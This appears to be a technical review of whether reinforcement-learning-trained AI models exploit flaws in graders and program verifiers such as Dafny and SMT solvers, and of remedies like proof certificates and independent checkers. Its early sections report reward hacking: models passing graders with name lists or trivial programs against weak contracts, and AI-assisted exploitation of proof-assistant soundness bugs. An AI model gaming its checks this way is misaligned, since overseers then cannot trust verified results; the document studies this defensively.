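Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to write code that a verifier wrongly accepts. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If that program is a verifier, a false acceptance earns the same reward as a real proof.

One acceptance can have a strong effect under the method Ma and colleagues used. For their largest model, they compared eight attempts at each task and measured how many standard deviations each score was above or below the group's average. If a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and only one of the eight attempts passes, that attempt scores about two and a half standard deviations above average and the other seven score slightly below. On a task where correct attempts are very rare, a false acceptance could be the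 only pass in its group.

*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovering knowledge with AI, describes how such errors could build up. If a system keeps its accepted results and learns from them, a false result can influence what it generates next, so the same error keeps coming back. *Mining or Synthesis?* adds that very large numbers of attempts let more answers to nearly impossible tasks into the training data, and these answers are the most likely to be false.

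Experiments confirm that optimisation finds errors in graders, at least when the errors are easy to find. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately built faulty graders for mathematical answers, structured commands to other software and short programs. These accepted 83%, 87% and 56%, respectively, of the wrong answers they were tested on. A simple search then reached an average reward of 0.97 on the faulty mathematics grader, although a stricter grader accepted only 15% of its answers. When the stricter grader supplied the reward, the two measures agreed.

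The search needed no access to the grader's code. In 94 of 100 trials on mathematics, it found a wrong answer that the grader accepted within two tries, and it always found one within four. Ray also tested math-verify, an existing grading library. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't clearly marked as the final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on how strict a grader should be.

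Ray's experiments are weak evidence of how quickly a model would find a bug in Dafny. Ray did not test any SMT-based verifier, and the search chose from a fixed set of answer templates, where most of the wrong ones passed. If only one wrong attempt in a million passed, a thousand tries would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave widely used language models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that explains why some go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader checked only whether the rule gave the right answer for each listed train, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

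To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Models trained with automatic rewards, including GPT-5, sometimes submitted lists, while the models without such training never did. The shortcuts became more common as the tasks got harder, with 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. They also increased with computing effort. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest setting, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest.

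The models in this comparison differed in more than their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model. One copy got its rewards from the original grader and the other from a stricter grader that renamed the trains. Only the first copy developed a growing gap between its pass rates on the two graders. This is good evidence that training on automatic rewards can teach a model to exploit a grader, though the experiment covered only one family of puzzles. The grader's code worked as designed, so the flaw was closer to a weak contract than to a soundness bug.

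### Training against Dafny

Tan's experiments are more relevant to this question because the reward came from Dafny itself. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming tasks. A program earned 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and nothing otherwise. Software checked that the model had not changed the contract or used common language features that bypass verification. The average reward on separate test tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

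Tan then examined the model's programs for five of the test tasks. In one, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the contract contained a function that computed the answer, and the model simply called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs. Tan concludes that the verifier had not failed and that training had optimised exactly the objective it was given.

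Tan then used a language model to filter out tasks with weak or revealing contracts, leaving 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. On this set, the average test reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Some of the difference may come from the new tasks and a different answer format. Still, one would expect lower scores if the model had relied heavily on weak contracts and found no equally easy substitute.

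Tan reports no verifier bug, but the experiment had little chance of revealing one. The first training run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. Even if every program had been wrong, a hypothetical error rate of one in a million would give only 0.2 expected false acceptances. An inspection of five tasks would probably have missed a rare false acceptance in the other tasks. At the same rate, a billion calls on wrong programs would yield about 1,000 false acceptances, so the result of a small experiment may not hold for training at a much larger scale.

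Ma and colleagues protected their training better against cheating, but their audit would not detect a soundness bug. A program that passes because the solver wrongly returned unsat may contain neither a changed contract nor an escape hatch, in which case it would earn the full verification bonus.

Their results nonetheless suggest that the model mostly learned to write better programs and proofs. After training on Dafny, the largest model's success rate on Verus tasks also rose, from 17.2% to 36.6%. Exploiting a bug in Dafny's translator should not have helped there, since Verus has its own translator. The model could still have exploited a bug in Z3, which both tools use, but it is a much simpler explanation that the model got better at programming and proof writing.

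### Why easier routes come first

Training can reinforce a behaviour only after the model has produced it. If a contract is weak, a trivial program can earn a reward on the first attempt, and similar contracts may recur across many tasks. A verifier bug might lead to a reward in one attempt in a million and then never appear again. Unless the model made very many attempts during training, it would probably learn to exploit weak contracts long before it encountered the bug.

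The same comparison holds without training. Of the programs that Vempaty and colleagues accepted under their strict procedure, 11% to 15% failed hidden tests, possibly in part because their contracts were incomplete. Even the 2% in the invented example is lower than that, and it applied only to an exceptionally hard task.

Losavio and colleagues argued that solver bugs are also difficult to reach through a verifier, because programmers do not write the solver's formula directly. Donaldson similarly notes that failed proofs are frustrating to repair because programmers control the solver's query only through annotations, whose effects they cannot easily see. This should also make it hard to steer a query toward a particular bug.

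An agent that doesn't understand a proof well can still get it to verify by making many attempts. Donaldson suggests using agents to repair proofs that break after an update, by adjusting annotations and solver settings until verification succeeds again. This selects for whatever the verifier accepts, but it is probably fairly safe, because a program that verified before the update is likely to be correct, and so most of the acceptances would be too. Repeated attempts are riskier on a new program that has never verified.

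Better defences could change which way of earning a reward with a wrong program is easiest. If a project blocks escape hatches, protects the contract from edits and removes weak contracts, verifier bugs would account for a larger share of the remaining false successes. The number of false successes caused by verifier bugs would not necessarily rise, but a model under strong pressure to succeed at tasks it cannot do would have fewer alternatives.

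### Deliberate use of a bug

The argument from improbability is weakest against an author who is looking for a bug. In the Lean and Rocq cases, people working with AI systems found soundness bugs and produced proofs that exploited them. AI systems therefore have some of the abilities needed to find and exploit such bugs, at least when someone directs them to search. Keles observes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a kernel bug.

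Exploiting a bug in a program verifier might be easier or harder than exploiting one in a proof assistant. SMT solvers contain far more code than a proof assistant's kernel and have had many more known soundness bugs. But an exploit would have to look like a plausible program and still trigger the bug after the verifier translates it into solver queries. Running a faulty program can also reveal the fault, whereas a proof of False in Lean is a purely logical contradiction. No published experiment has tested whether an AI agent can get a faulty Dafny or Verus program accepted by exploiting such a bug.

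The grading experiments are weaker evidence of intent than their vocabulary suggests. Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of trains in the form of a general rule, and they see this as possible pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task asked for a rule, so the format doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything.

The attacker could also be a person who uses an AI system to find a verifier bug and then submits a faulty program with a valid-looking proof. The danger is greatest where people accept code from strangers because it verifies. In a project whose members write and test their own code, an attacker would have to get past more than the verifier. Donaldson says nobody needs to trust an AI system's proofs "as long as the checker does its job", but an attacker would be looking for cases where it doesn't.

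### No public case so far

Searches of research papers and the web, up to early December 2026, found no public case of AI-written Dafny or Verus code that passed verification because of a bug in the tool. The searches did not cover Boogie by name, but they would have included Dafny programs, which go through it. In the known cases where AI-written programs verified but did the wrong thing, the causes were weak contracts, escape hatches, changed specifications or properties that the verifier was never asked to prove.

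This absence is only moderate evidence that such cases are rare. A false acceptance looks like any other success, and many studies just count the programs that pass. To discover one, someone would have to notice a verified program misbehaving, check that the contract really forbids the behaviour, rule out the compiler and libraries, and trace the error to the verifier. Few projects have published such an investigation.

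Philipp's project is one of the more informative exceptions, because it compared verified code with official test values and independent software. GNATprove used four SMT solvers on the project, and Philipp attributes none of the reported defects to them or to GNATprove. The hash functions and the AES cipher, which had proofs that their results were correct, also matched their official test values. But most of the other code had no such proofs, and Philipp trusted the verification tools without testing them separately.

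## Ways to check a verifier's answer

Most people who verify software trust their tools, as Philipp did, because few projects could audit several hundred thousand lines of solver code. But a smaller or independent program can sometimes confirm what a tool did, and then the tool doesn't have to be correct. Each of these checks covers only some layers of the trusted base.

### Proof certificates

Proof certificates take the solver out of the trusted base, because a separate checker goes through the reasoning behind each unsat answer. The query for the correct version of `Grow` was x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≤ x. A certificate for it could be this short:

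```
1.  x + 1 ≤ x     assumption, copied from the query
2.  1 ≤ 0         from line 1, subtracting x from both sides
3.  false         from line 2, by arithmetic
```

The checker looks up the rule named on each line and confirms that the line follows, without doing any search. The query for the faulty version, which returned 2x, is true when x = 0, so any proof of unsat would need at least one step that no correct rule allows. If a solver wrongly answered unsat, the checker would reject that step in its proof, and the verifier could then report a failure.

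Real certificates have the same structure. In Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, a certificate is a sequence of assumptions and steps that ends in a contradiction. Carcara checks such certificates. Nobody has proved Carcara correct, but *PICID* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, describes it as more trustworthy than most verifiers in that field because it is mature, checks small steps and uses exact arithmetic. cvc5 can also write certificates in its own format, CPC, whose rules its developers have defined for another checker, Ethos.

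A proof assistant can also serve as the checker. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sends a Lean statement to cvc5 and rebuilds the resulting CPC certificate as a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel then checks. The tool supports roughly 200 of the format's more than 660 rules, chosen to cover the most common reasoning. Of these, 163 have a matching Lean theorem that has been proved, and small proof-building programs or verified calculations handle the other 40 or so. If a certificate uses an unsupported rule, the tool leaves that step for the user to prove, so the gap doesn't let a false statement through.

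Rebuilding the proof inside Lean also guards against mistakes in the translation to the solver's language. SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one value, but a Lean type can be empty. A statement could therefore be false in Lean even though the solver correctly proves its translation. Lean-SMT can't rebuild the proof in that case, because a step that needs a value of the type works only if Lean can establish that one exists.

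Certificates take developers' time as well as computing time. According to *Alethe* (2021), making cvc5's proofs detailed enough took several months, as part of a complete redesign of CVC4's proof code. *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019) gives some idea of the computing time. It tested certificates on 21,125 problems about fixed-length binary numbers. CVC4 solved only 31 fewer problems when it kept a log of its reasoning, but about 6,600 fewer when it also had to turn the logs into complete certificates. A checker also rejected about 270 proofs from one of the underlying solvers. A rejected proof leaves the answer unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong, since the mistake may be in the record of the reasoning.

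Checking a verifier's answer takes less time than it once did. Mohamed and colleagues report that Lean-SMT usually takes at most about ten times as long as unverified checkers.

He, Zhang and Gupta (2026), in *crush*, tested proof checking on 754 verification conditions, most of them from verifiers built inside Lean, with a limit of five seconds per cvc5 call. Their tool proved 709 conditions when it accepted cvc5's answers without checking them, and 693 when it required a proof that Lean's kernel accepted. Requiring a checked proof lost only 16 conditions, or about 2%.

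Certificates account for little of this success, however. cvc5 could not write an Alethe certificate for 431 of the 503 conditions on which crush relied on it, partly because it doesn't yet produce certificates for reasoning about arrays. In most of these cases crush used only the unsat core, a shorter list of assertions that already contradict each other. Lean's own proof-search programs then found a proof from that list without further help. The core served as a hint, and if it had been wrong, the search would have failed.

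The extra time was moderate. On average, crush took 0.60 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for a rival tool that accepts its solver's answers without checking them. These averages cover the conditions in the largest set that both tools proved.

These figures don't apply directly to Dafny, Verus or F*, which send their queries to Z3. Lean-SMT rebuilds certificates only from cvc5, and He and colleagues also used cvc5. A typical Verus query also has thousands of lines of background axioms, so its certificate could be much longer than those in the experiments. For now, most people who use these verifiers accept Z3's unsat answers without checking them.

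### A solver that no human wrote

With a reliable checker, it matters much less who wrote the solver. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Sonnet 4.6, build an SMT solver from scratch. They wrote none of the code and barely inspected it. The solver handles only one theory, equality between terms that may contain unspecified functions, and doesn't support "for every" statements. It solved 7,468 of the standard benchmark problems for that theory, compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5.

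The first version of the solver ignored "and", "or" and "not" until Janota and Olšák pointed the agent to the relevant part of the standard. They also had the agent write a fuzzer that compared the solver with an established one. One of the agent's fixes corrected a wrong unsat answer caused by a missing constraint between the part of the solver that handles true and false and the part that handles equality.

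For unsatisfiable formulas, the solver writes a Lean proof. If Lean accepts the proof, a user can trust the answer even if a careless researcher or a language model wrote the solver, because a bug in the search can't produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. But Lean accepted a proof for only 285 of the formulas that Janota and Olšák tried, about 7%. In most other cases, Lean's proof search failed or ran out of time. Janota and Olšák found no incorrect proofs, which is encouraging, but for the remaining 93% of formulas a user still depends on the agent's code and on how thoroughly the fuzzer tested it.

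Even the 285 proofs require some trust, because the agent wrote the code that copies the original formula's assertions into each Lean file as axioms. The file then derives a contradiction from those axioms. If the code copied an assertion incorrectly, Lean would accept a valid refutation of a different formula. Comparing the axioms with the original formula is much easier than reviewing a solver, but somebody has to do it or write a small trusted program that does.

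Janota and Olšák found that getting the solver to output proofs was the hardest part of the project. The agent could repair its own invalid proofs, but it often left out information that Lean needed. Eventually the two researchers had to write an example by hand for it to imitate.

### Checking the translation

A certificate for an unsat answer doesn't establish that the formula matches the program. Parthasarathy and colleagues addressed this gap for Boogie with an extension that produces a second kind of certificate whenever Boogie verifies a program. This certificate is a proof, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, that the result is justified. It covers three phases: removing loops, replacing assignments with assumptions about fresh variables, and computing the verification condition.

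For `Grow`, the certificate has to prove that if the verification condition is true, no permitted run of the Boogie procedure fails. If a bug in one of these phases had dropped `assert r > x`, the condition would be true even though some runs of a faulty procedure failed. There would then be no valid proof that the condition rules out failures, so Isabelle would reject any certificate Boogie produced.

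Checking each run has a practical advantage over proving Boogie correct once and for all, because Boogie is large and keeps changing, and a proof about one version would not apply to the next. But every successful run needs its own Isabelle proof, and the developers must update the certificate generator whenever they change one of the three phases. Users must still trust the translation from Dafny to Boogie, Boogie's other transformations, and the background axioms.

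For a small, stable translation, a single proof may be the better choice. Such a proof exists for a step in crush that handles functions passed as values. Solvers generally accept only simpler formulas, so crush gives each of these functions a name, introduces a symbol that means "apply", and adds axioms that define the result of applying the symbol to the name. The proof shows that if the translated formulas are unsatisfiable, the original ones are too.

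The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some interpretation makes all the original formulas true. We can extend it by letting each new name stand for the function it replaced, and "apply" for ordinary application. The translated formulas are then true because they mean the same as the originals, and the new axioms are true because they describe what the functions do. The translated formulas are therefore satisfiable, which contradicts the assumption that they are not.

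This argument rules out contradictory axioms, the worst kind of axiom error, because axioms that are all true in one interpretation can't contradict each other. It covers only one step, for a limited part of Lean. Users can also add their own encodings, which crush doesn't check for correctness, so anyone who runs crush without rebuilding the proofs has to trust those encodings.

For Dafny, the most thorough option is the verified condition generator and compiler by Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, which replace trusted code both in generating the conditions for the solver and in compiling the program. Their proofs cover only a subset of Dafny, so a project that uses other features would have to rewrite its programs or do without these tools. Another program must still prove the conditions that the generator produces. Both proofs also depend on a formal definition of what Dafny programs mean,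 which could differ from what users believe they mean.

### Second solvers and independent kernels

A simpler precaution is to run a second solver on the same query. This protects against a wrong unsat result only if the verifier requires both solvers to return unsat, but GNATprove accepts a proof from any one of its solvers.

Checking an answer with a second solver helps less if the two solvers make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each solver wrongly answers unsat on one in a million satisfiable queries. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one query in a trillion. But if they shared a tenth of their errors, both would be wrong on about one in ten million, which is only ten times better than using one solver.

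Z3 and CVC4 have shared at least one error, a wrong answer of sat on a string formula. They probably share others, because their developers read the same standard, with the same unclear passages, and implement the same published algorithms. Both solvers also receive the same formula from the verifier, so comparing their answers can't reveal a mistake in how the verifier translated the program into that formula.

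Requiring agreement also loses every proof that only one tool can find. The results of He and colleagues give a rough idea of how many that might be, although they compared proof tools in Lean, not two SMT solvers. Crush and Lean's built-in `grind` both proved 632 of the 754 conditions, while only crush proved another 61 and only `grind` another 9. Requiring both to succeed would have rejected 70 of the 702 conditions that at least one of them proved.

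Independent kernels avoid most of this loss, because the proof already exists and a second kernel only has to replay it. This has become normal practice for important AI-written proofs. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 in 17.4 million lines of Lean, and that six checkers accepted the proof. Six acceptances are much stronger evidence than one, but weaker than six fully independent acceptances would be, because different checkers can accept the same false proof, as happened when the Collatz "disproof" also got past nanoda.

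A verified checker such as Candle has itself been proved correct, so its users don't have to rely on several programs having different bugs. Candle checks proofs only in the logic of HOL Light, so it can't check a Lean proof or an SMT certificate unless someone translates it first. The proof that Candle is correct was checked by another proof assistant. Users still have to trust that assistant's kernel, though a bug in it would matter only if it had hidden a mistake in this one proof.

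### Proofs about the compiled program

All the remedies so far check only the source code or a translation of it. If the proof is about the machine instructions, the compiler can't invalidate it. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives two more reasons to work at this level: a model of a processor can be simpler than a model of a whole programming language, and one model works for programs from any compiler.

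The obstacle has been the size of the proofs, which AI models can now write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to a library and check for a crash. The project turned the tests into formal specifications that cover every input up to a size limit.

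The specifications require the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 fuzz tests across the libraries, so the guarantee applies to the code those tests can reach, not to every function a library offers.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs written for Rocq. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives their length as about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction. Nobody needs to read them, because Rocq's kernel checks them. While attempting the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow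 in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The input is no larger than 64 MB.
- The processor is a RISC-V processor that behaves like the model, and Linux behaves like its model too. Faulty hardware is outside the proof.
- The program runs in a single thread.
- The program contains its own copy of every library it uses, including musl, a small version of the standard C library, and loads nothing when it starts.

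Leip points out, and Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, that most people instead use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with glibc, a larger C library that programs load at start-up. Someone who compiles the same source for an x86 laptop gets a different program and has to trust the compiler again. The proof is still good evidence about the source code, since a buffer overflow there would usually have appeared in the RISC-V version too.

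Leip's team, from the security companies Zellic and V12, is trying to close this gap. It has published a Lean proof about an x86 program that contains glibc, covering the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Including glibc makes the proof much harder. Its string comparison routine, in the version that the team's processor selects, has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while musl's has 14 instructions with 4 jumps on RISC-V. The theorem assumes one specific processor model, a Linux kernel that never refuses memory, and no outside interference with the process. It doesn't rule out the program getting stuck or crashing while glibc is starting up, although it limits what the program may do before that. So far the team has released proofs for some programs as a research preview, but not for a collection of widely used libraries.

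Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for ARM code compiled from its reference implementation (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which specify the properties and describe how the processor works. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still about as long as several novels, in a demanding notation. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one conversations that the team built around Signal's code, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

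In these three projects, users have to trust the proof assistant's kernel instead of the translator, the solver and the compiler. Kernel bugs, such as those Stérin found in Rocq, are a concern when a proof's author is untrusted, as an AI is. Nothing suggests that any of the library proofs exploits such a bug, but independent checkers are more useful here than for a proof that a person wrote in good faith.

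According to OpenNET, Anthropic and Theorem also had an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust. Its proof that it behaves like CPython, the standard interpreter, was done in Verus rather than at the machine level, which brings Verus, Z3 and the Rust compiler back into the trusted base. As a separate check, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, in about 850 programs, turned out to be known edge cases. Such a comparison can't cover every program, but it tests the specification, the verifier and the compiler together, without anyone needing to know which of them might be wrong.

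### After a solver bug is fixed

When developers fix a soundness bug in a solver, programs verified before the fix keep their "verified" label, even if it is wrong. Rerunning the proofs once the verifier includes the fixed solver can correct this, but it takes computing time.

Interpreting failures is harder. A proof that fails after the update may have depended on the bug, in which case the program could be wrong. Instability is probably the more common cause, but the error message may look the same in both cases. Letting an agent repair the proofs is therefore riskier than after a routine update. Someone should first check whether the program actually violates its contract, because a false acceptance is most likely to turn up among the failed proofs.

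Stored certificates would make rechecking old results easier. A project could replay them with a checker that never had the bug, without repeating the search, and would need to investigate only the certificates that failed. Neither repeating the search nor replaying certificates finds a bug that is still unknown.

Developers have to work out which bug reports are real. Z3's *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026), added to the solver's repository in January 2026, is a set of instructions for an AI agent that does part of this work. The agent starts when someone files a report, and also goes through open reports once a day, five to ten at a time. It takes the formula from the report, builds the current version of Z3, runs the formula under several configurations and posts what it observed. It isn't allowed to change code, attempt a fix or close a report, so its mistakes can waste developers'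 time but can't alter the solver.

Unsat answers are as hard for the agent to check as they are for everyone else. It is instructed to use proof validation when available. Otherwise it has to rely on differences between configurations and on the expected answer given in the bug report. The workflow can get reported bugs fixed sooner, but it doesn't remove any layer from the trusted base.

### What still gets through

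The table below shows how the remedies apply to faults in the `Grow` example. The last column assumes a proof that the compiled program meets the whole contract, and that this proof adds no axioms and is checked by a correct kernel.

| Fault | Certificate from the solver | Certificate for Boogie's run | Two solvers that must agree | Proof about the compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver wrongly answers unsat | Caught | Missed | Caught, unless they share the error | Caught |
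| Boogie drops the postcondition in a certified phase | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Background axioms contradict each other | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The compiler mistranslates x + 1 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The contract asks only for r ≥ x | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last column looks better than most existing proofs would, because most of them show only that a program doesn't crash, not that its result is right. Machine-level proofs also add a model of the processor and operating system, which can be wrong.

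Checking the verifier's answer doesn't help with the bottom row, because the program does meet the contract. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Running a contract on examples, as Wang and colleagues did, catches some mistakes in it. To catch the rest, a person who knows what the specification should require has to read it.

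It also helps to know which parts of a system the specification covers. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Seven months earlier, the system's developers had announced a project to verify all its core components in Lean. Gunton describes the resulting guarantees as strong, but only for certain parts of the system.

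In machine-checked mathematics, the problem is sometimes the statement itself. Novaknown reports that among 290 of the machine-checked files OpenAI released with its papers in October 2026, about 38 (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Running those files through more checkers would not have changed the verdict on any of them.
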